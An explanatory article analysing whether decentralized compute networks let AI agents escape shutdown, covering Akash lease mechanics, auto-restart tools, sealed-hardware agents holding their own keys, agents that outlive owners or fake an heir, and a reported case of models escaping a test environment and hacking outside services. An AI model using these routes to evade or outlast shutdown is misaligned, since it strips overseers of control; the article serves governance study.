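# How decentralized compute and inference networks affect the ability to shut AI agents down

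## What these networks are and what shutting an agent down involves

A decentralized compute network lets many independent owners rent out their computers under shared software rules, usually for payment in cryptocurrency. Some of these networks rent out the machines themselves, including the graphics processors that do most of the computation in running a large AI model. Others sell only a model's output. A customer of Amazon or Microsoft has a contract with one company, which owns the hardware, holds the account and sends the bill. On a decentralized network, different people do those jobs, and software does some of them automatically.

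An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions over many steps, with its own memory, tools and accounts. Agents sometimes misbehave, and the standard remedy is to shut them down. This assumes that whoever wants the agent off either controls the computer it runs on or can reach the person who does. Decentralized networks matter for AI safety because they make that assumption less certain. How much less depends on how the network works and which parts of the agent run on it.

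### An ordinary shutdown

When a company runs an agent on a rented cloud server, the operator (the person or organisation that deployed the agent) can shut it down by ending the process. The operator can also revoke the agent's credentials, the keys and passwords it uses to call its model, read mail or spend money. The process may keep running after that, but it can do very little. An operator that has lost access to the server can ask the cloud company to delete the virtual machine from outside. A regulator or court that cannot get the operator to act can also go to the cloud company. In autumn 2026, two firms announced faster ways to stop agents. OpenAI's *Control Room* halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and NVIDIA (2026) promises that Sentry will contain an agent within milliseconds. Both work only on systems that the operator or its partners run.

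A takedown stops one running copy of an agent by ending its process. A shutdown is harder because it requires stopping every running copy and preventing a restart. An agent is a set of files, and anyone who has the files can start it again. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026), a paper on agents that run on decentralized infrastructure, notes that after an open-source agent is removed, someone can deploy the same code elsewhere without permission.

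Software can also restart an agent that has been shut down. In February 2026 Akash, a marketplace for rented computers, co-hosted a hackathon in San Francisco where a tool called AkashGuard won third place. Javed (2026), in *Q1 2026 Report*, describes how AkashGuard checks the health of a customer's services every 30 seconds and has a language model diagnose any failure. If the model's confidence is above 70%, the tool closes the broken deployment, opens a new one, accepts an offer from a machine owner and waits until the replacement is live. Its makers wanted to keep services running overnight, and ordinary clouds offer automatic restarts too. But a tool of this kind could also undo the takedown of an agent within minutes. It would still need money in an account, a key to sign transactions, a copy of the software and a working model to diagnose failures, each of which a person could take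 away.

A second copy at a second cloud company would cause the same problem, so the gap between takedown and shutdown existed before decentralized networks. These networks may change how many parties one has to find and whether any of them can act on a request.

### What the operator wants

How hard it is to shut an agent down depends heavily on whether its operator is trying to help. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI halted some of its training after its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. In that case, the operator wanted its agents stopped. A willing operator can end a workload on a machine rented through a decentralized network in much the same way as on one rented from a cloud company, by giving the instruction to stop.

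That holds only while the operator is also the customer. If an agent, or a person who has copied it, rents a machine under a different account, the original operator may know exactly what is running there but have no more power over it than a bystander.

Other operators refuse to stop their agents or can no longer do so. If an operator loses the key to the account, goes out of business or dies, the agent keeps running as long as its bills are paid. Some operators deliberately gave up the power to stop their agents. Hu and Rong's main example is Spore.fun, a platform whose agents keep their secret keys inside sealed hardware, issue their own crypto tokens and can spawn further agents. According to Hu and Rong, even the original developers cannot terminate these agents after launch or access their keys.

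Even if an agent's developers have no off switch, the owner of the machine it runs on may still have one. Hu and Rong write that such an agent stays vulnerable to failures in any layer beneath it, from the network cables up. They usefully ask "who can decisively intervene when something must stop, change, or be ended". They also distinguish an agent's autonomy from its resistance to being stopped, which people often confuse. A highly autonomous agent can act for weeks without supervision while its operator keeps a working off switch, and a simple program that follows fixed rules can be very hard to stop if nobody has the power to override the system it runs on. Hu and Rong call this resistance sovereignty, in a narrow technical sense that implies no rightful authority. They attribute it to the infrastructure, so the same agent would lose it if moved to an ordinary cloud server.

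### Four parts that can sit in four places

An AI agent is often spread across several computers and services. Its controlling software passes instructions to the model, carries out the actions that the model's output calls for, and stores the results as memory. An ordinary processor can run this software, but the model needs more computing power. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference, and it may happen on the same machine or on somebody else's servers. The money to pay for both may be on a card, in prepaid credit or in a self-custody wallet, a cryptocurrency account that only the holder of its secret key controls. The agent acts through outside accounts, such as email, messaging, social media or a code repository.

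Akash Agents, a service that a member of the Akash community built in early 2026, shows how one agent can depend on several separate services. As Javed describes it, a user supplies two access keys, one for Akash Console, the web page for renting machines, and one for AkashML, a separate inference service that runs on Akash hardware. The user picks an agent, such as the open-source assistant OpenClaw, and it starts. OpenClaw connects to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Discord. The agent's software and memory are therefore on a stranger's machine, its model runs behind AkashML, the rent comes out of an Akash account, and everything the agent says passes through a messaging company. Akash accurately markets the result as an agent on decentralized compute, but an agent that works through WhatsApp still depends on Meta.

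Losing any one part may be enough to stop an agent. Without the controlling software, the model receives no requests and sits idle. If the memory is also lost and nobody kept a backup, a restarted copy has no record of what the agent was doing. Without the model, the software can't choose its next step. NVIDIA built Sentry around this dependence by running it on hardware that occupies the only network path between the agent and its model. If the money runs out, the machine's owner stops providing the machine, or the inference service stops answering.

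Losing an outside account can silence an agent even when all its other parts are intact. Truth Terminal, an AI-run social media personality, obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and supporters launched a token around it that briefly reached a value of $1 billion. Despite this money, its public existence depended on one account at Twitter, now X, which the company could have suspended at any time. Hu and Rong consider this a single point of failure.

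Removing one of these parts may not stop an agent, because replacements exist. Another owner will rent out a machine, another service will run a similar model, and a new messaging account can take minutes to open. Whether the removal works depends on how quickly the agent, or a person helping it, can find a substitute. Cutting off anything other than the controlling software, such as the model, the money or the accounts, may disable an agent but does not delete it. The agent can resume where it left off if someone restores what it was missing.

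An agent's designer could try to rely on fewer outsiders by keeping the agent's parts together. In Hu and Rong's general description of a sovereign agent, the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the memory and the private keys all sit inside one protected environment. An inference company could then no longer cut the agent off, but losing a single machine would mean losing nearly everything unless the designer had arranged for copies.

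### Four kinds of network

The networks differ in which of these parts they can hold. A rental marketplace such as Akash, an often-cited example, can hold almost all of them. Akash's hosts, who own the machines, rent out processors, memory and storage. Customers can run almost any software on these machines if it is packaged as a container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. Akash Network's *Providers & Leases* describes a host as a data center or infrastructure operator, so the popular image of an agent spread across thousands of home computers does not fit Akash very well. Javed reports that in early 2026 Akash opened sign-ups for Homenode, which lets people with high-end consumer graphics cards join as hosts, so the image now fits slightly better than it did.

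Inference protocols sell only a model's output. The customer sends text and gets text back, but can't install programs on the network's machines. An agent could therefore get its model from such a network, but its controlling software would have to run elsewhere. Gonka is one such protocol. Its hosts run the models off the blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, and the blockchain records balances and proofs that the hosts have done the work. Gonka's *FAQ* describes the project as a protocol and states that it is not a company.

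Anyone who wants a model withdrawn from Gonka needs a vote, as does anyone who wants to add or update one. Anyone with a valid governance key can pay a fee and make a proposal, but only hosts vote, and their voting weight depends on how much computing power they have proved they contribute. After an initial period of about six months, a host gets a fifth of its weight automatically and has to lock up coins as collateral to use the rest. The network can destroy part of that collateral if the host returns invalid results or drops offline. Hardware owners therefore decide which models Gonka serves, and the largest owners have the most say. Bittensor, an older and better-known network, consists of "subnets", each a separate market for one kind of digital work. On inference subnets, some participants run models and others score the output, and the scores determine who earns what.

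Petals instead splits one large model across many machines. A modern language model is a stack of layers, each of which takes the output of the layer below as its input. Each volunteer's computer holds a few consecutive layers, so no volunteer needs a machine big enough for the whole model. The user's computer sends the intermediate results from one volunteer to the next until the last layer has run. If a volunteer leaves, the user's software looks for another machine that holds the same layers, and the process fails only if some layer has no host left. As with Gonka, though, the program that directs the agent runs on the user's side.

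Confidential clouds rent out machines with a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor whose contents the machine's owner is not meant to read or alter. Phala is the usual example, and Spore.fun's agents run on it. The hardware can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which code it is running, so a customer can remotely check what a stranger's machine is running. These protections don't settle whether the owner can still turn the machine off.

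These categories overlap. Akash sells inference through AkashML and has announced confidential machines. The more important distinction is between all of these networks and companies such as Vast.ai and Salad, which also rent out other people's hardware but, for shutdown purposes, are more like an ordinary cloud than like Akash. Vast.ai runs a website where individuals and data centers list their machines. Salad pays the owners of gaming computers to run jobs when they are not playing. The hosts may be as scattered as those of a decentralized network, or more so. But one company holds the customer's account, takes the payment and places the job, so it can close the account and end the customer's jobs no matter who owns the machines.

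### The life of a lease

Akash publishes its procedures in enough detail to trace one workload from start to finish and identify who could stop it at each point. The customer first writes a file that lists the containers to run, the resources they need and the highest acceptable price. According to Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, the customer then records the request on the Akash blockchain and pays a deposit into escrow, an account from which the network's software will later pay the host. The minimum deposit is about 5 ACT, a credit pegged to the dollar that customers get by destroying some of the network's own token, AKT, or by paying with a credit card.

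Recording the request opens an order, which stays open for about five minutes. Nothing is running yet. The customer can cancel the order, and hosts can let it lapse by not bidding on it.

Bids usually arrive within two minutes because a program on the host's side does the bidding. Hosts put down a deposit with each bid, which Akash Network returns once the bid closes. When bidding, a host can see what resources the customer wants but not what software will run on them. That information is in the full specification, called the manifest, which never goes on the blockchain. The customer sends the manifest directly to the winning host only after accepting its bid, when the host has already committed its machine.

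Accepting a bid creates the lease, the agreement under which the host runs the workload at a fixed price. According to Akash Network's *Manifest Service*, the host's software then waits a limited time for the customer to send the manifest. If the customer never sends it, the host can close the lease. Once it arrives, the host's machine downloads the containers and starts them, typically in under a minute. The whole process, from order to running agent, can take less than five minutes, and nobody on the host's side has to read anything.

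Once the agent is running, the customer (whoever holds the key to the account that placed the order) can end it at any time with one transaction. The keyholder could be the operator, a thief or the agent itself. The same key lets its holder change the container's version or startup command during the lease, so a cooperative operator could replace the agent with something harmless without giving up the machine.

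A lease also ends when the money in escrow runs out. Escrow pays the host for every block, the unit in which the blockchain records transactions, and a new block comes about every six seconds. In an example from Akash Network, a lease costs 0.01 ACT per block, which is 6 ACT an hour or 144 a day. At that price the minimum deposit would last 50 minutes. When the balance reaches zero, the lease closes automatically and the containers stop at once. This is a safeguard against abandoned agents, but it can be slow. Akash recommends a deposit that covers 30 to 90 days for services that should run indefinitely, so an operator who took that advice and then disappeared could leave behind an agent with up to 90 days of hosting paid for.

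The host can also close its side of the lease. The command in Akash Network's *Lease Management* takes one of four reason codes: instability, planned decommissioning, a manifest that never arrived, or "unspecified". None covers bad behavior by the software, so a host who objected to an agent's actions would presumably have to choose "unspecified". By default, the closure takes effect immediately.

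Since the summer of 2026, customers on Akash Network have been able to require notice before a host closes their lease. An upgrade scheduled for 11 June, whose text appears in Polkachu's *Prop 328*, introduced a notice period that customer and host agree on when the host bids. It was meant for hosts who needed to replace hardware but had no way to warn their customers, who could lose data when a machine went away. Under the rules in Akash Network's *Resource Reclamation*, a customer may demand between one hour and 30 days' notice, and a host that does not offer it cannot bid on that order. The host must announce that it wants the machine back and wait until the notice period ends before closing the lease, while still collecting full rent. The customer can still leave at any time, and the lease still ends immediately if the escrow account is empty.

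Two details make the 30-day notice period less of a problem than it looks for someone who needs an agent stopped today. First, hosts do not offer notice unless they switch the option on, and Akash Network's *Reclamation* advises them to leave it off unless they have their own means of starting the notice period, because version 0.1.1 of the standard command-line tool has no command for it. Second, although the blockchain rejects an early attempt to close the lease, the containers run on a machine that the host administers. Akash Network tells hosts to compare the lease records with what their machines are running, since the two can differ. A host who stopped the containers by hand during the notice period would break its agreement with the customer, but the agent would still stop.

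This procedure includes no one at Akash who can close someone else's lease. Voters on the network can change the rules for every lease through a software upgrade, as they did in June, but that is a slow way to deal with one agent.

Closing a lease on Akash Network may not shut an agent down permanently. If the customer closes the lease but not the deployment, which is the larger request the lease belongs to, the software posts a new order on the same terms and hosts can bid again. An operator who wants the agent gone for good has to close the deployment as well. If the host closes the lease, the software pauses the request and posts no new order, so the customer has to reopen it. The customer gets back the unspent part of the deposit and can spend it on another host.

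## The argument that these networks can put an agent beyond shutdown

Some researchers think that an agent that can move between hosts and uses cryptocurrency and sealed hardware can become impossible to shut down. Botao Amber Hu of the University of Oxford and Helena Rong of New York University Shanghai have made the fullest case for this view. They worry that the methods companies and governments now use to control AI will fail on such agents.

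Hu and Rong's claim is narrower than the word "unstoppable" suggests. They argue only that no one person, company or government could end an agent alone, and they define an agent's sovereignty as "the practical absence of unilateral override power over a system's continued existence". An agent would still stop if every host on its network agreed to drop it, and Hu and Rong accept that people acting together might succeed where one party fails. They also point out that an agent depends on token markets for funding and on hosts for machines, which gives people some economic leverage over it.

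That distinction mattered in 2016 with The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Halting it took a disputed change to the whole network's software, as Hu and Fangting recall in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026). Much of a worldwide network had to act together to stop that one program, and few misbehaving agents would attract that much effort.

### Six layers between the agent and an off switch

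Hu and Rong describe five layers of technology beneath a decentralized agent, which is itself the sixth layer. The first layer is the cables, data centers and wireless links that carry data. Telecoms companies own this equipment and national laws apply to it, but data can take many routes. The second layer is the internet's routing rules, which send traffic around a blocked path. The third is the blockchain, which holds the agent's money and runs smart contracts. A smart contract is a program that all the blockchain's computers execute and that nobody can change or halt alone, unless its author built in a way to do so. The fourth layer is a compute network, such as Phala or io.net, which matches jobs with hosts and pays the hosts. The fifth layer, directly beneath the agent, is sealed hardware.

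Each layer removes a power that somebody has on an ordinary cloud. For example, the developer can't rewrite the contract, and the host can't copy the agent's keys. Hu and Rong write that an agent on this stack inherits protection from every layer.

This protection is hard to reconcile with the agent's dependence on every layer, since a system that needs six things to work at once is usually more fragile than a system that needs one. The argument is strongest if every layer has its own replacements, so that a second cable takes over from the first and a new host from the old one, and no single loss stops the agent. A layer with only one or two suppliers would be the obvious place to stop an agent. Sealed hardware looks like a candidate, since it comes from a handful of chipmakers such as Intel, AMD and Nvidia. Hu and Rong reply that the makers designed it so that even they can't remotely access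 what's inside.

### What makes some agents harder to stop than others

Hu and Rong place agents on a scale of "infrastructural hardness" instead of classing them as stoppable or unstoppable. Hardness is how strongly the technology an agent runs on resists collapse or interference by one party. Six properties raise it, including the number and spread of machines that execute the agent's work and the agent's self-custody of keys, credentials and money. Another is governance by protocol, where changing a network's settings takes broad agreement instead of one administrator's decision. A fourth is economic resilience, which means having enough resources to survive the loss of any single provider.

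The remaining two concern change over time. Code is immutable if nobody can modify it after deployment. Path dependency is the degree to which past choices limit later ones. For instance, adding a removal power would be hard in a network that thousands of customers joined because it had none.

The scale has no units, and Hu and Rong don't say how much each property counts. It works well enough for clear cases. They put Spore.fun's agents near the hard end and Truth Terminal lower, and they treat Freysa, an agent that guarded a prize fund, as sovereign only over that fund. But a regulator can't use the scale to determine whether one phone call could still shut down a particular agent.

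An agent on the Solana blockchain shows that unchangeable code may achieve little without the other properties. According to *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), nobody has been able to change the programs that govern this agent since 2 August 2026, when its developer irrevocably gave up the power to do so. But the agent can take a step only if Solana is running, the agent's wallet contains money, a process outside the blockchain supplies a cryptographic proof for the step, and the holder of a designated key signs a description of the agent's surroundings. The operator controls both the process and the key, so anyone who wants the agent stopped can go to the operator, just as with an agent on Amazon's cloud.

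### Why nobody seems responsible

Hu and Rong argue that if an agent on such a stack defrauds someone, the victim can hold no one to account, because accountability "systematically evaporates" on the way up the stack. The cable company only carries encrypted traffic, and the internet provider only passes data along. The computers that maintain the blockchain process every valid transaction, and by their account an owner who refused some of them would break the network's rules and lose money. Neither the host nor the chipmaker knows what is running in the sealed part of the host's machine. The agent itself isn't a legal person, so no court can fine or imprison it.

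Philosophers had noticed parts of this problem long before. Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 about the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them is clearly to blame. In 2004 Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn, because their makers can't foresee what they will do. Hu and Rong add that these earlier writers asked whom to blame for a machine's behavior but assumed that somebody could still turn the machine off.

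The layer-by-layer argument is weakest where it infers that nobody can stop an agent because nobody is responsible for it. A cable company may be blameless for a message and still be able to cut the cable. Similarly, a host that can't read a workload may still be able to end it, as long as somebody can tell the host which workload to end. The argument therefore also needs to claim that outsiders can't trace an agent to a machine, or that the agent will have moved by the time they do.

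If that claim holds, many of the usual safety measures stop working. A rule that a human must approve risky actions can't be enforced if the agent signs its own transactions. Auditors can't inspect a sealed agent. Regulators can't require a safety assessment before launch, because no one needs permission to launch. An agent that creates new agents may also soon differ from anything the assessors saw.

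In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (May 2026), Hu and Rong distinguish the two problems more clearly. An accountability gap exists when nobody can find a person to hold responsible, and an incapacitation gap exists when the responsible person is known but can't change or end the running system. They argue that either gap is enough to prevent anyone from controlling the system by giving people orders.

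The May paper also redefines the six layers to describe the agent itself: the model's weights, its training, the computers it runs on, the software that turns the model into an agent, the agent's identity, and its ownership. It includes training because groups of strangers have begun to train models together over the internet. One such group, Covenant, produced a model with 72 billion parameters, and no single member of such a group can withdraw the model. Hu and Rong argue that no layer has to be fully decentralized for control to fail, because partial decentralization in several layers adds up.

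They also argue that an agent need not run on a decentralized network to benefit from one. It can run on an ordinary cloud server until someone puts pressure on its operator, then move, as long as that option exists and keeps getting cheaper. If they are right, counting the agents that run on these networks today would badly understate the problem. But an agent that could move looks the same as one that couldn't until somebody tries to stop it.

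### Four ways the law falls short

*Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) sets out the case against ordinary law as four "invalidities", which it credits to an earlier paper, *Is Decentralized Artificial Intelligence Governable?* (Hu, Rong and Tay, 2025). Territorial invalidity means no single country's laws fully cover an agent on a borderless network. Technical invalidity means the agent's design resists control from outside. Enforcement invalidity means punishing the people who launched an agent may not stop it. Accountability invalidity means the agent has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it or charge it with a crime.

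The argument depends mostly on its technical and enforcement points. The point about legal personality is weaker because no AI agent is a legal person, including the ones on Amazon's servers, and courts have managed by pursuing the people behind the software. An agent's lack of legal personality matters only when those people are missing or powerless to stop it. The territorial point is also weaker than it sounds, because every host's machine is in some country, and a local court can reach it even if no court can reach them all.

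Hu and Rong's argument about enforcement has a precedent outside AI. Tornado Cash is a service on Ethereum that mixes people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. It kept running even after a co-founder, Alexey Pertsev, was sentenced to more than five years in prison.

The precedent applies only partly to AI agents. Tornado Cash consists of small programs that every computer on the Ethereum network can execute, and an AI model is far too big for that. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by university and industry researchers, explains that all of a blockchain's servers have to repeat every computation, which rules out heavy AI work. An agent's wallet and some of its rules can be kept on Ethereum, but its model has to run on particular machines that belong to particular people. Pertsev's case is therefore good evidence that jailing a developer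 may not stop a smart contract, but weaker evidence about an agent that needs a graphics processor every time it acts.

The advocates differ on how governable decentralized agents are. An announcement for an NYU talk described them as "inherently ungovernable" under traditional legal frameworks. In their February paper, Hu and Rong call it premature to conclude that governance is impossible. They and their co-authors would rather build rules into the networks, for example by giving each agent a registered identity and a reputation that hosts could check before accepting its work. That would restore some control, but only on networks that adopted such rules.

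### Agents that escape, and agents that outlive their owners

Allen and colleagues, who are outside Hu's circle, reach similar conclusions. They coin the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that cannot be shut down and that may also hold wallets, social media accounts and other tools. They write that such an agent could arise if someone releases it on purpose, perhaps maliciously, or if an agent built for ordinary work escapes its test environment and copies itself. They note that the company running a conventional platform can suspend a misbehaving agent or reverse a fraudulent payment, whereas decentralized infrastructure has no such company and its payments are final. They leave the question of who could detect such agents and shut them down as an open research problem.

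They also see a gap in financial regulation. In the United States, it has mostly applied to businesses that exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. An agent that pays other agents directly from a wallet it controls can bypass those businesses. Prosecutors in the Tornado Cash cases argued that maintaining the service amounted to running a regulated business. Applying that argument to an agent that funds and deploys its own services would first require deciding who operates the agent.

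Allen and colleagues write that AI models cannot yet copy themselves onto outside machines. They cite tests in which models could rent cloud servers and write self-spreading programs but struggled with identity checks. This limit may not last, because the tests used older models and decentralized networks could remove the need to pass identity checks. Hu and Long (2026), in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, describe these networks as selling computation to any buyer, including software, without an account or a company's consent.

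An agent can also lose its owner without escaping. Hu and Fangting consider what happens when the owner dies, loses the keys, or is an online collective whose members drift away. The blockchain doesn't record these events, so the agent keeps trading and paying its bills with no one watching or correcting it. Over time its behavior may shift toward whatever brings in money. Hu and Fangting call such agents "feral" and compare them to feral cats, which do great damage to wildlife because they are healthy and hunt well. A feral agent stops running if its wallet is empty, but anyone who sends it money can restart it, even decades later.

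As a remedy, Hu and Fangting imagine a rule, written into the network, that every agent must have a human owner and a named heir, and then they try to break it. In the last round of the exercise, an agent hires people to pass identity checks on its behalf, uses the results to create a fictitious owner and in effect becomes its own heir. Hu and Fangting played both sides with the help of language models, so the exercise shows how such a rule might fail but not how often or how soon. They also concede that some control would remain outside the network, where websites can delist an agent and the companies that issue dollar-backed tokens can freeze its funds.

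Hu and Long, by contrast, want people to be able to leave an agent behind on purpose. In their design, a person writes instructions for an agent that starts after the person's death and spends only the investment returns on its fund. If its host disappears, the agent stays dormant until someone revives it for a reward. Only a method the person approved in advance can end it. Hu and Long have built a website where people draft and rehearse such wills, but they have not activated any. They describe the underlying blockchain as "unstoppable in practice while contingent in principle", because it lasts only as long as many separate people choose to maintain it.

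Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, holds a version of this view that depends less on cryptocurrency. *on the loose*, an essay in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, starts with the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The models' weights never left OpenAI's hardware, so someone could have unplugged it as a last resort. Ball thinks it is inevitable that some agents' weights will eventually be in no single place where that is possible. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls agents that sustain themselves without human involvement a near-term possibility. Ball sees one built-in limit, which is that large models are expensive to run. In Ball's account, the agents could spread across dozens of ordinary cloud companies. If so, decentralized networks would make it easier for agents to get beyond shutdown but would not be necessary.

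### Why some builders want this

Some people deliberately build agents without an off switch, for reasons other than malice. To learn those reasons, Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 developers, founders and researchers and analyzed ten recorded talks by prominent figures in the field. The interview group was small and recruited partly through the participants' own contacts, so the study shows why people build these agents but not how common each opinion is.

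The main reason to give an agent sole control of its keys is to gain people's trust. Someone who deposits money with an agent has to worry that its developer will take the money or secretly change the software. If only the agent holds the keys, the developer can't do either. One interviewee said that people trust an agent's token because no human holds the keys and could suddenly sell everything. Another, who works for a decentralized cloud provider, saw sealed hardware as the only way to convince depositors that an agent has no back door.

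Others want agents that resist censorship and don't depend on a single company, which can change its terms or close an account. Some want reliability. The creator of a blockchain social app said that people come and go, while an agent can keep carrying out a policy without anyone getting up at 3 a.m. to sign a transaction. There is also a financial motive. Akash Network promotes a customer, LLABS, whose agents rent more machines by themselves when demand rises.

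Hu and Long offer the most sympathetic reason for putting an agent beyond shutdown, which is that it could carry out a person's wishes after their death. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, and Brod refused. An agent that nobody could overrule would have burned them, including *The Trial*. Hu and Long admit that executors who disobeyed have often benefited the living.

In all these cases, the lack of an off switch is the builders' selling point. Hu and colleagues observe that a kill switch would defeat the purpose of the design, which is to remove the need for a trusted human, because users would have to trust whoever controlled the switch. Honest builders as well as criminals would therefore resist a safety rule that required one.

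Even so, the developer of a Spore.fun agent told the interviewers that the team had added a kill switch that stops the server from running an agent if the market value of its token falls for two weeks. If the switch works automatically, this may be compatible with the claim that the developers can't terminate the agents. But the switch depends on price, so a harmful agent with a popular token would keep running. Another interviewee, who builds games on blockchains, said that most of today's agents collapse when someone cuts off their data feeds or their access to outside services. A third worried that it is very hard to prove an agent has stopped for good.

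Not everyone with a stake in these networks wants to fund such agents. In October 2025, Moloch Research asked holders of Akash's token for $75,200 to develop agents that hold their own funds and manage their own machines (*Digital Immortality Framework*, 2025). It presented the project as a defense of crypto's founding ideals against centralization, and as a way for Akash to capture a market before the big cloud companies did. Voters rejected the proposal, with 53.69% against and 42.51% in favor. The result doesn't show whether they objected to the aim, the price or the team. The vote denied the funding but did not ban such agents from Akash.

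Ball has met people, a few of them quite wealthy, who said they intend to release swarms of self-sustaining agents for less commercial reasons, either as performance art or because they believe mere computation can't be dangerous.

### The argument in five premises

On this view, an agent on these networks can reach a point where nobody can permanently stop every copy of it. This follows only if five premises are true of the same agent at the same time. Much of the evidence so far comes from separate cases, such as Tornado Cash and Truth Terminal, that each support only some of the premises. Spore.fun comes closest to meeting all five.

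1. Hosts are plentiful, so an agent that loses one machine can always find another that is able to run it and its model. Testing this requires a count of idle machines by type and by owner. A market may list thousands of processors and still have few that can run a capable model, and one firm may own most of those.

2. No one party can remove a workload from all of the hosts. A network's rules and software show who has that power on paper. Records of actual removals are better evidence, because the company behind a network's main website or payment service may have more power in practice than the rules give it.

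3. Hosts cannot see what they run. Attacks on sealed processors bear on this, and so does the share of hosts that have such processors at all. It also matters whether a host can switch off a workload it can't read, and whether an outsider can work out which host to ask.

4. The agent can pay. Months of wallet records would show whether its earnings cover its rent once gifts and purchases by fans are left out. An experiment could then check whether it still pays after someone freezes part of its money.

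5. Courts and regulators can find nobody to order who is able to comply. The evidence here is legal history: which developers, hosts and token issuers have received orders, whether they obeyed, and whether the software was still running afterwards.

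## The argument that these networks add little to the risk

The argument that these networks add to the risk needs five premises to hold for the same agent, so a skeptic has to refute only one. A skeptic can also accept all five and reply that an agent able to survive on a decentralized network would have survived just as well somewhere else. The skeptical case is scattered, mostly across writing on other subjects, but it consists of three arguments: every machine has an owner, the networks are too small, and an escaped agent has better places to go.

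### Every machine has an owner

Every program runs on a physical machine that somebody owns and supplies with electricity. A decentralized network therefore has many control points rather than none, where a control point is a party or component that can stop a workload, block it or cut off its resources. A host on Akash can switch off a server just as Amazon can. If an agent has copies on ten hosts, someone has to contact all ten to shut it down, which is tedious, but it is clear how to do it.

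This argument rests partly on an observation by Allen and colleagues that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only". A network can list hundreds of hosts while one company runs the website that nearly all customers use. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on governing AI systems that many separate sites train together, adds that anyone can download an open-weight model, whose weights are public, but running one at scale takes specialized processors. These are mostly in large clusters and cost more than most people can afford, so authorities can intervene by controlling access to them. The same paper warns that a true peer-to-peer network could remove that option, because there would be no obvious participant to hold accountable.

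Hu and Fangting reject the argument from ownership and list the parties who share responsibility for an agent, "none of whom can stop it". But their list leaves out the owner of the machine the agent is running on.

The skeptics are right that somebody can nearly always stop a given copy, but that person may not do it. The host has to learn that the agent is there, believe the complaint, and care more about it than about the income from hosting the agent. In the *AI 2027* Rogue Replication Timeline, a fictional offshoot of a well-known forecast by the AI Futures Project, an ordinary cloud provider notices several accounts buying large amounts of computing power with cryptocurrency and guesses that a very capable AI is behind them. Reporting it would probably mean losing the AI without compensation, so the provider, or a dishonest employee, copies the model's weights and sells access to them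 instead. A host on a decentralized network could face the same temptation.

Ownership also helps less with a shutdown than with a takedown, because a shutdown requires every host that might accept the next copy to refuse. If 20 hosts could take the agent and each has an independent 95% chance of refusing when asked, the chance that all 20 refuse is only about 36%. Real hosts are not independent, which supports the skeptics, because a single court order, marketplace or change to the hosts' software might reach most of them together. The argument from ownership therefore depends on how much the hosts have in common.

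### Too small to matter

Another reason to doubt that decentralized networks add much to the risk is that they hold only a small share of the world's AI hardware. Allen and colleagues write that mainstream AI developers have not yet adopted decentralized ways of managing infrastructure to any real extent, and that the industry still needs to give its customers a rigorous comparison of costs with centralized platforms.

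Volunteer computing has reached only a small fraction of the computing power that a large AI company can buy. Long (2024) notes in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* that the largest volunteer effort, Folding@home, peaked in March 2020 at 1.2 exaFLOPS, or 1.2 billion billion calculations per second, with over two million devices. The processors that Meta alone planned to buy by the end of 2024 could in theory reach about 350 exaFLOPS, almost 300 times as much. This ratio is rough because the two figures count calculations of different precision, but adjusting for precision would not close the gap.

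This is a good reason to doubt that rogue agents could get more computing power than a large AI company. It is a weaker reason to think that someone could shut them all down, since one agent may need only a single server. A network with a thousandth of the industry's hardware could still have room for a great many agents.

Size does affect how far a population of agents could grow. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, borrow an equation from ecology to describe this. In the simplest case, where each agent tries on its own to set up more agents, the population *N* changes according to:

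τ · dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

Here τ is the average time an attempt takes, *q* is the chance that it succeeds, κ is the average number of agents a success adds, and μ is the fraction of existing agents lost in the same period. The population grows only if *q* is greater than μ/κ. As a made-up example, if each success adds two agents and 10% of agents are lost in each period, the population grows only if more than 5% of attempts succeed. If agents become harder to remove and losses fall to 4%, the threshold falls to 2%.

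A small network could therefore matter more than its share of hardware suggests if agents on it are unusually hard to remove, because it would lower μ even if it added little to κ. But Crawley and Tanaka assume that computing power never runs short, and they note that κ would have to vary with the population if it did. On a small network, it would run short early. Once agents had filled the suitable idle machines, new ones could start only as old ones disappeared, so the population would level off, though well above zero.

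Crawley and Tanaka's main result gives the skeptics another argument. If agents cooperate, a larger group is more likely to succeed at breaking into computers. Below some critical population the agents die out, and above it they multiply, even if no individual agent becomes more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. A network too small to hold the critical number couldn't sustain such a population by itself. But agents on other kinds of machine would count toward the same total, and nobody knows the critical number. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and do not offer it as a forecast.

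### Better places to run

An escaped agent could rent an ordinary cloud server, run on hacked computers or on hardware that a willing person owns, or stay hidden in its own developer's data centers. If those options serve it better, restricting decentralized networks would accomplish little. This third argument is the most serious challenge to Hu and Rong's conclusion, because it could be true even if everything they write about decentralized networks is correct.

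Published analyses of the threat mostly describe agents that can get computing power without a decentralized network. Crawley and Tanaka list three ways: stolen keys to commercial AI services, hacked computers that run open-weight models, and outside servers to which an agent has copied its own weights. They cite cryptojacking, in which criminals secretly use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, as a precedent.

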